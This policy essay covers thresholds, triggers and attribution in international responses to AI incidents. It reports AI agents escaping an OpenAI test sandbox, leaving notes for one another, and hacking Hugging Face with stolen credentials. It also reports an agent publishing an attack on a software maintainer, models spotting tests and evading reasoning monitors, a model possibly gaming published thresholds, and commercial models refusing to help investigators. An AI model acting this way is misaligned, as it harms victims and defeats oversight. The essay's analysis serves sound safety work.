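Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* (2016) records that the index reached the 5% line at 1:12 p.m. on the first trading day, Monday 4 January. Trading resumed after the pause, and within about six minutes the index reached 7% and the market closed. On Thursday 7 January the first halt came at about 9:42 a.m., and the market closed for the day at around 10:00, half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that night.

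The China Securities Regulatory Commission said the circuit breaker had not been the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good. Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker* reported that the commission blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors sell as the index approaches the limit and so push the index past it. Analysts cited in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) said its two trigger levels were too low and too close together.

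*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models how a known threshold for halting trading could make a halt more likely. Investors can't sell during a halt, however bad the news becomes, so some sell early as the market approaches the threshold. The price then has to fall further to attract buyers, which brings the threshold closer and frightens more investors into selling. The researchers also looked at trading in American stock index futures from 2013 to 2020 (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). Price swings and trading volumes increased as the market neared a halt, as the model predicts. Frightened investors would presumably trade more in a falling market anyway, so the match is suggestive but not conclusive.

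Other research disagrees. American markets halted four times in March 2020, each time after a 7% fall, and the exchanges' working group found no evidence of a magnet effect. It noted that prices kept falling after trading resumed, to lows of 8% to 12.2% below the previous close, so 7% didn't seem to be a special level. This argument is rather weak because it concerns how far prices fell, not how fast people sold as prices approached the threshold. The exchanges' trade body, WFE, offers better evidence that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. Both organisations represent exchanges, which have an interest in defending their own rules.

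Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, list 33 studies of trading halts and of limits on how far a price may move in a day. Twenty-one found a magnet effect and 12 did not. The two that examined China's 2016 circuit breaker reached opposite conclusions. Some studies, including *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018), have found that limits make traders more cautious. Sifat and Mohamad conclude that there is no consensus, partly because researchers rarely have a good way to estimate what would have happened without the limit.

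Differences in how halts are designed may explain some of the disagreement. An earlier American circuit breaker failed in much the same way as China's. On 27 October 1997, trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. after the Dow Jones index had fallen by 350 points, or about 4.5%. It resumed at 3:06, and by 3:30 the index had dropped another 200 points and the market closed for the day. The working group reports a view that the low thresholds, the short distance between them and the prospect of an early close may have added to the selling. In March 2020, by contrast, the next threshold was at 13%, and crossing it would have brought only another 15-minute pause. A rush therefore seems most likely when the threshold for a severe consequence is just past the threshold for a mild one. But the working group could not assess the 20% threshold, which does close the market for the day, because the market has never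 come close enough to it.

In AI, developers and governments might rush to act before a response is triggered. A developer that expects to cross a capability threshold and then face a long pause has a reason to finish training or release a model first. A company that expects its data centres to be cut off might move copies of its model abroad, which would make containment harder. Chinese companies behaved the same way, but more slowly, when they bought large stocks of AI chips before American export controls tightened.

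A coalition could leave a wide gap between its first response and its most severe one, or backdate a freeze so that anything a developer had rushed to do in the previous month would not count. It could also change what the trigger measures. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* models a halt that depends on how much prices swing instead of how far they have fallen, and finds that this reduces the magnet effect. Chen similarly recommends looking for direct signs that a market has stopped working. Supporters of ambiguity can cite the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, whose models, as described in Sifat and Mohamad's survey, suggest leaving some randomness in the decision to halt so that traders can't plan around it.

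### Whether hiding the line helps

One objection to publishing a threshold is that people can stop just short of it. To see what they would do if they didn't know where it was, suppose an actor gains 1 for every unit of risk it takes, up to 100, and receives a single penalty if it crosses the threshold.

If the threshold is 50 and everyone knows it, the actor stops just short of it and gains almost 50. Any penalty above 50 has this effect, because going all the way to 100 and incurring the penalty would leave the actor with less.

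Now suppose the line is hidden and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If the actor takes *x* units of risk, the chance that it crosses the line is *x*/100, so with a penalty of *P* it expects to gain

*x* − *P* × *x*/100

With a penalty of 150, the actor's expected payoff is −0.5*x*, so it takes no risk. With a penalty of 80, the payoff is 0.2*x*, which is largest at 100, so the actor takes every risk available. Hiding the line removes all the risk in the first case and doubles it in the second. The result depends on whether the penalty is more than 100, and a coalition may not know how much a developer or foreign government stands to gain.

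The probing Schelling described makes hidden lines less effective. Suppose the actor can increase its risk in small steps and finds out immediately when it has crossed the line. Once penalized, it faces no further penalty, so it goes on to 100. With a penalty of 150, its best plan is to stop at 25 if it hasn't crossed the line by then. This gives it a 75% chance of keeping 25 and a 25% chance of ending up with 100 − 150 = −50, for an expected gain of 6.25. The same penalty deterred all risk when the actor had to choose once.

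| | Average risk taken, penalty of 80 | Average risk taken, penalty of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Known line at 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Hidden line, one choice | 100 | 0 |
| Hidden line, small steps | 84 | 44 |
| Hidden line, small steps, and crossing it ends the activity | 18 | 0 |
| Published range, with the line somewhere between 40 and 60 | 40 | 40 |

A coalition gains much more from keeping its thresholds secret if it can shut down a dangerous project that crosses one than if it can only fine the people running it.

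Making the threshold uncertain within a narrow range pushes the actor down to the bottom of that range under both penalties. However, a published threshold of 40 would have exactly the same effect, so the coalition gains nothing from the uncertainty that it couldn't get from a stricter threshold.

The example also assumes that the coalition always imposes the penalty, which is less likely if the line is secret and outsiders can't hold members to it. If members imposed a penalty of 150 only half the time, the expected penalty would be 75, and the actor would go back to taking every risk. A developer would also struggle to report events that met a condition it had never seen.

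A coalition can get most of the benefit of surprise without keeping its threshold secret. Drivers know the speed limit but not where the police will be. Likewise, a coalition could publish its threshold and the consequences of crossing it, but not disclose which logs its inspectors will examine or when. This would make it riskier for a developer to hide an incident or describe a serious one as minor, though it would not stop a developer from honestly staying below the threshold.

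### AI systems that may know the rules

Developers train models on huge amounts of public text, so a future model may well have learned the terms of a published agreement. A model working against its overseers could in principle use those terms to avoid triggering a response, just as a government could.

The evidence so far concerns whether models recognise tests. In 2026, the system cards that developers publish with new models continued to report signs that models sometimes do. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November, described more such signs and reported that the model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings are good reasons to worry about the reliability of tests and monitoring, but they do not show that the model was trying to stay below a threshold for a joint response. No public evidence appears to show any model doing so.

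A model that recognises tests can undermine a trigger without aiming to. If it behaves more cautiously when it suspects a test, its results will make it look safer than it is in ordinary use. A trigger that depends on test results might then fail to fire when it should. Triggers based on what a model has done to real systems are less vulnerable to this, but they fire later.

Keeping a threshold secret from a model would be difficult. The coalition would have to keep it out of training data and any documents that officials handle with AI tools, and a capable model might still guess it from the coalition's earlier responses. It seems more practical to assume that the model knows the threshold and to rely on evidence it can't easily alter, such as records that a cloud provider keeps on separate systems.

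## Establishing what caused an incident before acting

When an alert arrives, a coalition may know that something has gone wrong but not why. Attribution involves four questions, and different people hold the evidence for each:

| Question | Useful evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Was an AI system the cause? | The speed, number and pattern of actions in the affected computers' logs | The victim |
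| Which system was it? | Records of what each model produced and when | The developer, or the company hosting the model |
| Who ran it? | Accounts, payments, rented servers, network addresses | Model and cloud providers |
| Did anyone instruct it? | Prompts, task files, the model's written reasoning | The operator, and sometimes the model provider |

The victim can often answer the first question alone, but the operator has the best evidence on the fourth and may have the most reason to hide it.

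Attribution is fastest when one cooperative company holds most of the evidence. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using its Claude Code tool to break into about 30 organisations. The attackers were working through Anthropic's service, so the company could read their instructions and close their accounts. It mapped the operation in about ten days and concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider would have had a record of their instructions.

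### How OpenAI traced a break-in to its own models

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was harder to trace because the victim and the operator each had half of the evidence. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which AI agents find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It had switched off some safeguards to see how capable the models were, and it ran the agents in a sandbox, a closed environment without direct internet access. The agents could get software only through Artifactory, a program that stores copies of software packages on OpenAI's servers.

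OpenAI had already had several warnings, which it described in a technical report in August. In May, agents stuck on tasks with missing files began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory. By 26 May some had used it to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed at around the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network, but the staff on call advised that the test need not stop. The agents then overloaded Artifactory, which went down on 4 July. Responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it, so they rebuilt it and blocked the routes the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within minutes of midnight on the 8th.

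The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tasks. They found login credentials that some of its users had accidentally made public, and on 11 July they uploaded a dataset that made its servers reveal passwords and other secrets. By early on 12 July they had administrator access to several groups of servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to ExploitGym or a similar test, according to the Hugging Face timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

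| Date in July | What happened | Days since agents first ran commands at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Agents run their first commands on a Hugging Face production server | 0 |
| 13 | Last agent action in Hugging Face's reconstruction | 2 |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible | 5 |
| 17 | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether its own data is affected | 6 |
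| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents | 8 |
| 20 | The two companies match their evidence | 9 |
| 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models did it | 10 |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, using AI tools that sort through security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system that took thousands of separate actions, but said the company did not know which model the system used. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement.

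Investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions, largely from logs on a computer that belonged to neither company. The agents had taken over a customer's program on Modal, a cloud computing service, and launched the attack from there. Hugging Face retrieved the logs while fighting off the intrusion. The commercial AI models it first tried to use for the analysis refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead.

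OpenAI made the connection partly by luck. Its alert on 19 July concerned an attack on its own infrastructure, which had played no part in the break-in. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face credentials in an online account that the agents had used for storage, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

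Vectra AI, a security company, argues that the case was solved only because OpenAI came forward. That may be slightly too strong, since Hugging Face had a clue pointing to OpenAI's server, but OpenAI's help clearly made attribution much faster and more certain. The companies' first public accounts differed. As The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted, OpenAI described stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. The August report shows that the agents had used all three.

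Identifying the system took even longer. OpenAI found that an experimental model, which it never meant to release, had carried out most of the activity, and that GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part. On 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything running on that family of experimental models, but it then found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

KQED explains that the models "were told to hack" but not to break into another company. Establishing this required access to OpenAI's records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises examining the agents' behaviour. An American company could invite these American investigators in fairly easily, but Chinese and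 American developers would probably hesitate to give investigators from each other's countries the same access.

*Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026), a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the incident exposed deep flaws in both developers' security and AI regulation. The incident also exposes a weakness in any government's promise to warn others about its own country's models. For most of July, the US government could not have given such a warning, because OpenAI itself did not know that its models were responsible.

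### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026, a coding agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Shambaugh knew almost at once that an AI system was probably involved. Willison (2026) noted that the agent's submitted change was clearly AI-generated and that its account seemed to be running on OpenClaw.

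It was harder to establish who deployed the agent and which language model it used. The AI Incident Database lists both as unknown. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that someone came forward as the operator in mid-February but stayed anonymous. This person called the project a "social experiment" and said the agent had run on an isolated virtual machine and switched between several AI models. Each model's provider would therefore have seen only part of what the agent did.

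The Decoder reports that the operator denied commissioning the post or reading it before the agent published it. That may well be true, but outsiders have only an anonymous person's word for it. It can also be unclear what counts as an instruction. An operator might tell an agent to stand its ground and never apologise, without asking it to attack anyone. If the agent then published an attack, reasonable officials could disagree about whether the operator had instructed it.

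Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien propose in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that AI agents dealing with critical infrastructure should carry persistent, verifiable identifiers. These would help identify agents run by honest operators, but an attacker could remove the identifier or steal someone else's, much as OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials. An identifier would therefore not prove who was running an agent, although its absence would be a reason to block the agent.

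### What each definition requires the parties to prove

The definition of a control incident from NIST, NSA and CISA excludes actions that an operator or attacker directed, so nobody can apply it confidently before answering the fourth question. This is workable for developers, the document's main audience, because they have their own prompts and task files, but much less so for victims and foreign governments.

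The disclosure of 16 July shows the difficulty. Hugging Face suggested that the attacker was using either a hosted model that someone had "jailbroken", meaning tricked into ignoring its safeguards, or an unrestricted open-weight model. Both guesses assumed that a person was directing the attack. If a coalition had already been using the American definition and had relied on Hugging Face's best guess, it would have treated the incident as outside the agreement until OpenAI came forward.

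Gomez and colleagues leave intent out of their eight questions, and the 2025 espionage campaign qualified for escalation under their framework even though a state was behind it. The International Health Regulations also cover disease "irrespective of origin or source". Doctors have good reason to treat people before anyone knows who is responsible. After someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, health officials offered antibiotics to thousands of people who might have inhaled the spores. The FBI did not publicly name the scientist it held responsible until 2008.

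#### A state that calls its attack a malfunction

A government could use an AI agent to attack a neighbour's power grid and then claim that it had lost control of the agent. This excuse has become more believable since July 2026. After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own agents had hacked companies during tests, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*.

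Under the American definition, the coalition would have to decide whether to believe the government before it knew which rules applied. If it believed the government, the incident would qualify for a joint response, and the victim might share logs from which the attacker could learn how well its methods had worked. If it didn't, it would need evidence of an instruction, and the attacker would hold that evidence.

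If the definition leaves intent out, the coalition can immediately ask the government to stop the agent and let others check that it has stopped. A government that had lost control would normally want help. One that was lying about this would have to end its own attack or refuse in front of the other parties.

Refusing an inspection would be suspicious, but how suspicious depends on how often honest governments refuse. Suppose the coalition initially thinks an attack and a malfunction are equally likely, and that 80% of attackers would refuse. If only 20% of honest governments would refuse, a refusal raises the probability of an attack from 50% to 80%. If 60% of honest governments would refuse, perhaps to protect military secrets, the probability rises only to 57%.

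If a coalition ignores intent, an attacker could also escape punishment. The coalition can limit this risk by using the intent-free definition only for warnings and containment. It should not promise to forgive an incident or waive anyone's right to respond to an attack until it knows who gave the AI its instructions.

#### A state that others wrongly blame

In February 1998, hackers broke into American military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. Within weeks, investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and an Israeli hacker who had been coaching them.

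A similar mistake could easily happen with AI. Schneier writes that if a Chinese company's model had broken into Hugging Face, "this would be an international crisis". Even correctly identifying a model as Chinese wouldn't show that a Chinese company or the Chinese government had used it. A criminal in any country could have downloaded GLM-5.2, the Chinese model Hugging Face used to investigate the attack, and carried out an attack with it.

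With the American definition in the agreement, a government could declare that the incident was an instructed attack and therefore not covered by the agreement. The accused government would lose access to the agreement's procedures when it most needed them, and would have to prove that nobody in its country had given an order. If the definition had no intent requirement, a government could still ask for help stopping the model without accusing anyone. But this protects a suspected country only while the response is mild. If the coalition cuts off the wrong country's data centres, the damage is the same whether or not anyone has accused that country of bad intentions.

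### How long governments take to attribute cyberattacks

On 12 May 2017 the WannaCry worm began encrypting files and demanding payment to unlock them. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. That afternoon Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered a web address he had found in the worm's code. The address turned out to be a kill switch, and registering it stopped most new infections.

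Three days later a Google researcher pointed out that WannaCry shared code with earlier North Korean malware. By mid-June, according to the *Washington Post*, the NSA had linked the worm to North Korea with moderate confidence. On 18 December, the US government publicly blamed North Korea. Public attribution had taken seven months, but Hutchins hadn't needed to know who wrote the worm to contain it within hours.

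Other cases also took much longer than a coalition could wait to contain an escaped model:

| Attack | Date | First formal public attribution by the US government | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | North Korea, 19 December 2014 | 25 days |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | North Korea, 18 December 2017 | 7 months |
| NotPetya, malware disguised as ransomware | 27 June 2017 | Russia, 15 February 2018 | nearly 8 months |
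| Winter Olympics in South Korea | 9 February 2018 | Russia, 19 October 2020 | 2 years 8 months |
| Viasat satellite network | 24 February 2022 | Russia, 10 May 2022 | 11 weeks |

Investigators need less time than these delays suggest, because governments often reach a private conclusion well before they announce it. They may be waiting for allies to agree, or protecting a source. OpenAI, on the other hand, confessed without having to be persuaded, so its ten days could easily be too short an estimate for an incident with a less cooperative operator.

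The Olympics case also shows why a quick answer can be wrong. The attackers had planted false clues in their software, and some early analyses pointed to North Korea. AI agents may create false clues by accident. A contributor to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) warned in a publication by SANS, a security training organisation, that investigators now face an adversary that unintentionally fabricates large amounts of evidence. The contributor recommends rebuilding affected computers from clean copies instead of reconstructing an attack path that may never have existed. Rebuilding would restore the service, but investigators should save the logs first if they still hope to find out who was responsible.

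American intelligence agencies rate their confidence in a judgement as low, moderate or high, according to the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind it. They express likelihood separately, so even "high confidence" doesn't correspond to specific odds. An agreement that required high confidence would still leave its members to decide what chance of error they could accept.

### How much proof a response needs

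Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argued in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) that attribution is a matter of degree, and that how much effort governments put into it depends partly on the stakes. A simple calculation shows how the stakes also affect the proof a coalition needs.

Let *p* be the probability that the coalition is right about the cause. If it is right, its response prevents *H* units of harm, after subtracting any harm the response itself does. If it is wrong, the response does *W* units of harm and prevents nothing. Acting is better than doing nothing if the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm:

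*pH* > (1 − *p*)*W*

Rearranging this gives

*p* > *W* / (*H* + *W*)

If a response would prevent 20 units of harm, the coalition needs the following level of proof:

| Harm of acting wrongly (*W*) | Example | Minimum probability of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asking a developer to search its logs | about 5% |
| 5 | Blocking traffic from one server | 20% |
| 30 | Cutting off a cloud region | 60% |
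| 180 | Attacking a data centre in another country | 90% |

The examples are only illustrative, and in practice *H* would vary too, since a telephone call usually prevents less harm than a shutdown.

If investigators had suspected ten developers equally on 16 July 2026, each would have had a 10% chance of being responsible. That would have been enough to justify asking all ten to search their logs for the stolen credentials, but far too low to justify cutting one of them off. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact on 17 July, three days before they made the connection, and might have made it sooner if they had compared credentials and server names then.

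In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) reach a similar conclusion about legal duties. They argue that governments require incident reports in order to learn the facts, so the duty to report should not depend on developers establishing those facts first. They would apply narrower conditions only to more onerous disclosures.

The response also determines which facts the coalition must get right. To block a server, it needs to know that the harmful traffic is coming from there. To ask a developer to shut down a model, it needs to know which model is involved. To punish a government, it needs to answer all four questions correctly. If the chance of answering each one correctly is 90%, given that the earlier answers are right, the chance of getting all four right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which barely passes the 60% test in the table.

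#### When waiting is better than acting

The formula compares acting now with never acting, but a coalition can often wait for better evidence. Suppose it would know the cause for certain by tomorrow, and that waiting would allow *L* units of harm that it could have prevented today. If it waits, it never responds wrongly, and its expected benefit is *p*(*H* − *L*). Acting now is better only if

*pH* − (1 − *p*)*W* > *p*(*H* − *L*)

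which simplifies to

*p* > *W* / (*L* + *W*)

The loss from delay has replaced the benefit of the whole response in the calculation. If *W* is 30 and a day's delay causes a loss of 2, the coalition should act today only if it is at least 94% sure, instead of 60%. If the system is spreading quickly and the loss would be 20, the threshold falls back to 60%.

The harm from delay can be hard to judge. Agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own research systems on 19 July, although the attack on Hugging Face had seemed to be over since 13 July and waiting would have looked almost harmless. Hugging Face could not have known about these break-ins, and OpenAI only began to discover them that day.

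Governments may also judge *W* selfishly. Most of the harm from a wrongful shutdown falls on the accused country, while the governments ordering it get most of the protection. An agreement could reduce this bias by making members compensate anyone they wrongly cut off.

A coalition should accept weak evidence and ignore intent when a response takes little effort and risks little harm. While the cause is still uncertain, members can warn one another, save logs, compare stolen credentials and ask developers to check their models. They can also block a particular server if they are reasonably sure the attack is coming from it.

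Drastic responses need much stronger evidence, and the kind of evidence depends on whether the aim is containment or punishment. Before cutting off a cloud region, members should be confident that the system is running there and that waiting would cause serious harm. Before imposing sanctions or retaliating, they also need to know whether anyone told the system to attack, but they can usually wait for that answer once the system has stopped spreading.

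## Agreements that combine fixed and discretionary parts

If a warning requires little evidence and a shutdown requires a lot, drafters have no reason to write the terms for both in the same way. Many working agreements are precise about some things and loose about others, and drafters in other fields have combined the two in at least five ways.

### Fixed duties to warn, with a free choice about force

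In a September 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon also had to make every effort to render it harmless. In other unexplained incidents, each side could offer or request information if it thought this worthwhile. The agreement left open what either would do if a weapon went off. NATO's treaty similarly combines a firm duty to consult with a loose duty to help.

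The word "unexplained" would be useful in an AI agreement because a government couldn't delay the call while it investigated whether anyone had given an order. Two enemies could accept the duty to call during the Cold War because the call didn't commit either of them to anything drastic. The US–China channel on AI has no comparable description of what each side must report, at least in public.

However, a government that stays silent may face no penalty, and one that reports an incident may get no help. The 1971 agreement has never been tested by the accidental nuclear detonation it was written for. When an explosion crippled a Soviet missile submarine near Bermuda in October 1986, Moscow told Washington within about a day. But Soviet leaders had learned from Chernobyl that spring how bad silence looked, so the agreement may not be why they told Washington.

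Chatham House suggests that governments could also make signing easier by drafting a crisis agreement now and leaving the hardest questions, such as enforcement and limits on sovereignty, until they bring it into force. They would then risk arguing about those questions in the middle of an incident.

### Graded levels with a response attached to each

China sorts most kinds of emergency into four levels of severity. For industrial accidents, State Council rules from 2007 set the boundaries in numbers and specify who must investigate:

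| Level | Deaths | Direct losses (yuan) | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fewer than 3 | Under 10 million | County |
| Relatively serious | 3 to 9 | 10 to 50 million | City |
| Serious | 10 to 29 | 50 to 100 million | Province |
| Especially serious | 30 or more | 100 million or more | State Council |

An accident's level is the highest it reaches on any measure, including serious injuries. The company must report the accident within an hour, and each tier of government then has two hours to pass the report up. The accident's level determines how high the report goes.

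A separate law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases: officials try to prevent it and prepare for it, watch for warning signs, contain the damage and rescue people, and rebuild. In February 2025 China's national emergency plan listed AI security among the dangers to monitor, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September TC260, the committee that writes the country's cybersecurity standards, issued emergency guidelines for generative AI. They use the same four phases, sort incidents into ten categories and define four levels of severity.

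*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending this framework to catastrophic risks. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public already have to pass a security assessment covering 31 risks. The paper would also require them to test for dangerous capabilities and maintain a policy that sets several capability thresholds above the current model's level, with safeguards planned for each. These measures cover the first two phases, before anything has gone wrong. For the third, the paper suggests that companies suspend access to a dangerous model and that cloud providers cut off the hardware a rogue model needs to spread.

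Graded levels avoid an all-or-nothing decision, because a small incident gets a small response. Officials also know in advance who is in charge of a large incident. But levels based on deaths and losses could understate how serious a rogue AI incident is. If a coalition had copied the Chinese accident table, the break-in at Hugging Face would probably have counted as ordinary, because nobody died and the losses were modest. The levels should probably depend on what the system did and whether anyone can stop it.

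Someone may also want to stay under each boundary. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied a related Chinese scheme that set yearly ceilings on accidental deaths for each province. Officials who exceeded the ceilings damaged their chances of promotion. Reported deaths ended up just below the ceilings suspiciously often, which suggests that officials manipulated the figures.

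Another worry is that no single step in a series of small ones may be enough to make people stop. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, METR's policy director feared that giving up "binary thresholds" would let risk rise gradually. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to put such thresholds into law.

Chinese regulators don't always wait for an incident to be assigned a level before they act. In early 2026, after the agent platform OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments, regulators restricted its use in state-owned firms and government agencies over data security concerns. They seem to have acted on their own judgement of the risk, which a system of graded levels still allows.

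### A default that goes ahead unless the parties stop it

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and the UN Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. Western governments worried that Russia or China would veto new sanctions if Iran cheated, so the drafters included a procedure, known as "snapback", that no veto could block. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution.

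It combines a vague condition, which the complaining government judges for itself, with an almost automatic consequence.

Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay it for up to six months if Iran resumed talks with the United States, let inspectors back in and accounted for more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. They decided Iran had not done enough. On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and a week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

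The mechanism worked as its drafters intended, because Russia and China could not block it. But they and Iran refused to accept the result. They argued that the three European governments had skipped steps in the deal's dispute procedure and had broken the deal themselves, in particular by keeping some sanctions they should have lifted in 2023. The Europeans replied that Iran had been exceeding the agreed limits since 2019. On 18 October, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire, Iran, Russia and China declared that it had ended and that the whole matter was closed. European governments enforced the restored sanctions, but China, which buys most of Iran's exported oil, did not recognise them.

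A dispute in 2020 had foreshadowed this. The Trump administration, which had left the deal two years earlier, tried to start the snapback, arguing that the resolution still listed the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members disagreed. The United States announced that the sanctions were back, but almost no other country enforced them, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in 2021.

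An AI coalition could agree that cloud companies will isolate specified servers six hours after an alert unless most members vote against it. A government could not then protect its own company simply by stalling. Cloud companies could also isolate the servers themselves, whereas sanctions depend on dozens of governments to enforce them. But the agreement would have to specify who can issue an alert and who decides whether it was issued properly, since anyone who dislikes the outcome will challenge the procedure. If an alert is false and the members don't meet in time to vote, the servers will be isolated anyway.

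### A public outer line with confidential detail

American banks must report any customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The threshold is public, so some people split a large sum into smaller deposits. Banks therefore also look for suspicious patterns below the threshold, using criteria they don't publish, and they aren't allowed to tell a customer that they have reported such a pattern. Splitting deposits to avoid a report is itself a crime.

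An AI agreement could publicly require that any model running on hardware its developer doesn't control be reported, while cloud companies and governments privately share the signs they look for. Honest developers would have a rule to follow, and keeping the signs confidential would make it harder for anyone else, or for a capable model, to narrowly avoid detection.

Outsiders can't tell whether officials apply the confidential part of such an agreement fairly. In 2017 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of cases in which the authorities had seized money because deposits appeared to be split to avoid reporting rules, and found that most of the money in them came from legal sources. Many of the owners were small businesses. A developer that lost access to its servers for matching an unpublished pattern would find it as hard to defend itself as those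 owners did, so a coalition would need an independent reviewer who could see the criteria and hear appeals.

Another problem is that the $10,000 limit has not changed since the early 1970s, when that sum was worth about $75,000 in today's money. Ordinary transactions now trigger it, and banks file around 20 million of these reports a year.

### Thresholds with a date for revision

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows how a treaty can keep its numerical limits up to date. Its parties must review the limits at least every four years in light of the latest science. They can then tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote, which binds all parties, including those that voted against, without another round of ratification. The original text required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. In 1990 the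 parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

The quick procedure can change numbers but not scope. The parties needed the Kigali Amendment to add hydrofluorocarbons, and it binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI coalition could similarly let a two-thirds vote change the size of incident that members must report, but require every member's consent for a new kind of response. No member could loosen its own threshold alone, whereas Anthropic could do so with its safety policy.

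A four-year review cycle would be much too long for AI. If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a limit on computation would be 81 times too high (3⁴) by the end of the cycle. With a review every six months, it would be about 1.7 times too high. But frequent reviews give companies more opportunities to lobby for looser limits, and a developer that expects a limit to rise soon may wait before reporting anything close to it. California has a weaker version of this design. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update some of SB 53's definitions, but the legislature doesn't have to follow the advice.

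### When developers are parties

Developers control the models and hold much of the evidence about an incident, so a coalition would want them to join. But they compete with each other, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds outright, such as agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a joint pause in AI development could look like an agreement to limit output.

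Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and the other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit. If each developer decides alone whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement to challenge. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, although one developer's failed test still stops another's work. A formal agreement to pause carries the most legal risk.

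Arguing that an agreement protects safety may not help in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling it "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company would have to risk years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiff's loss to find out.

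#### The slowdown lawsuit and the waiver

On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day.

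Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued all four companies in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that the public exchange amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs object to the companies agreeing among themselves, but accept that any company may slow down by itself and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption.

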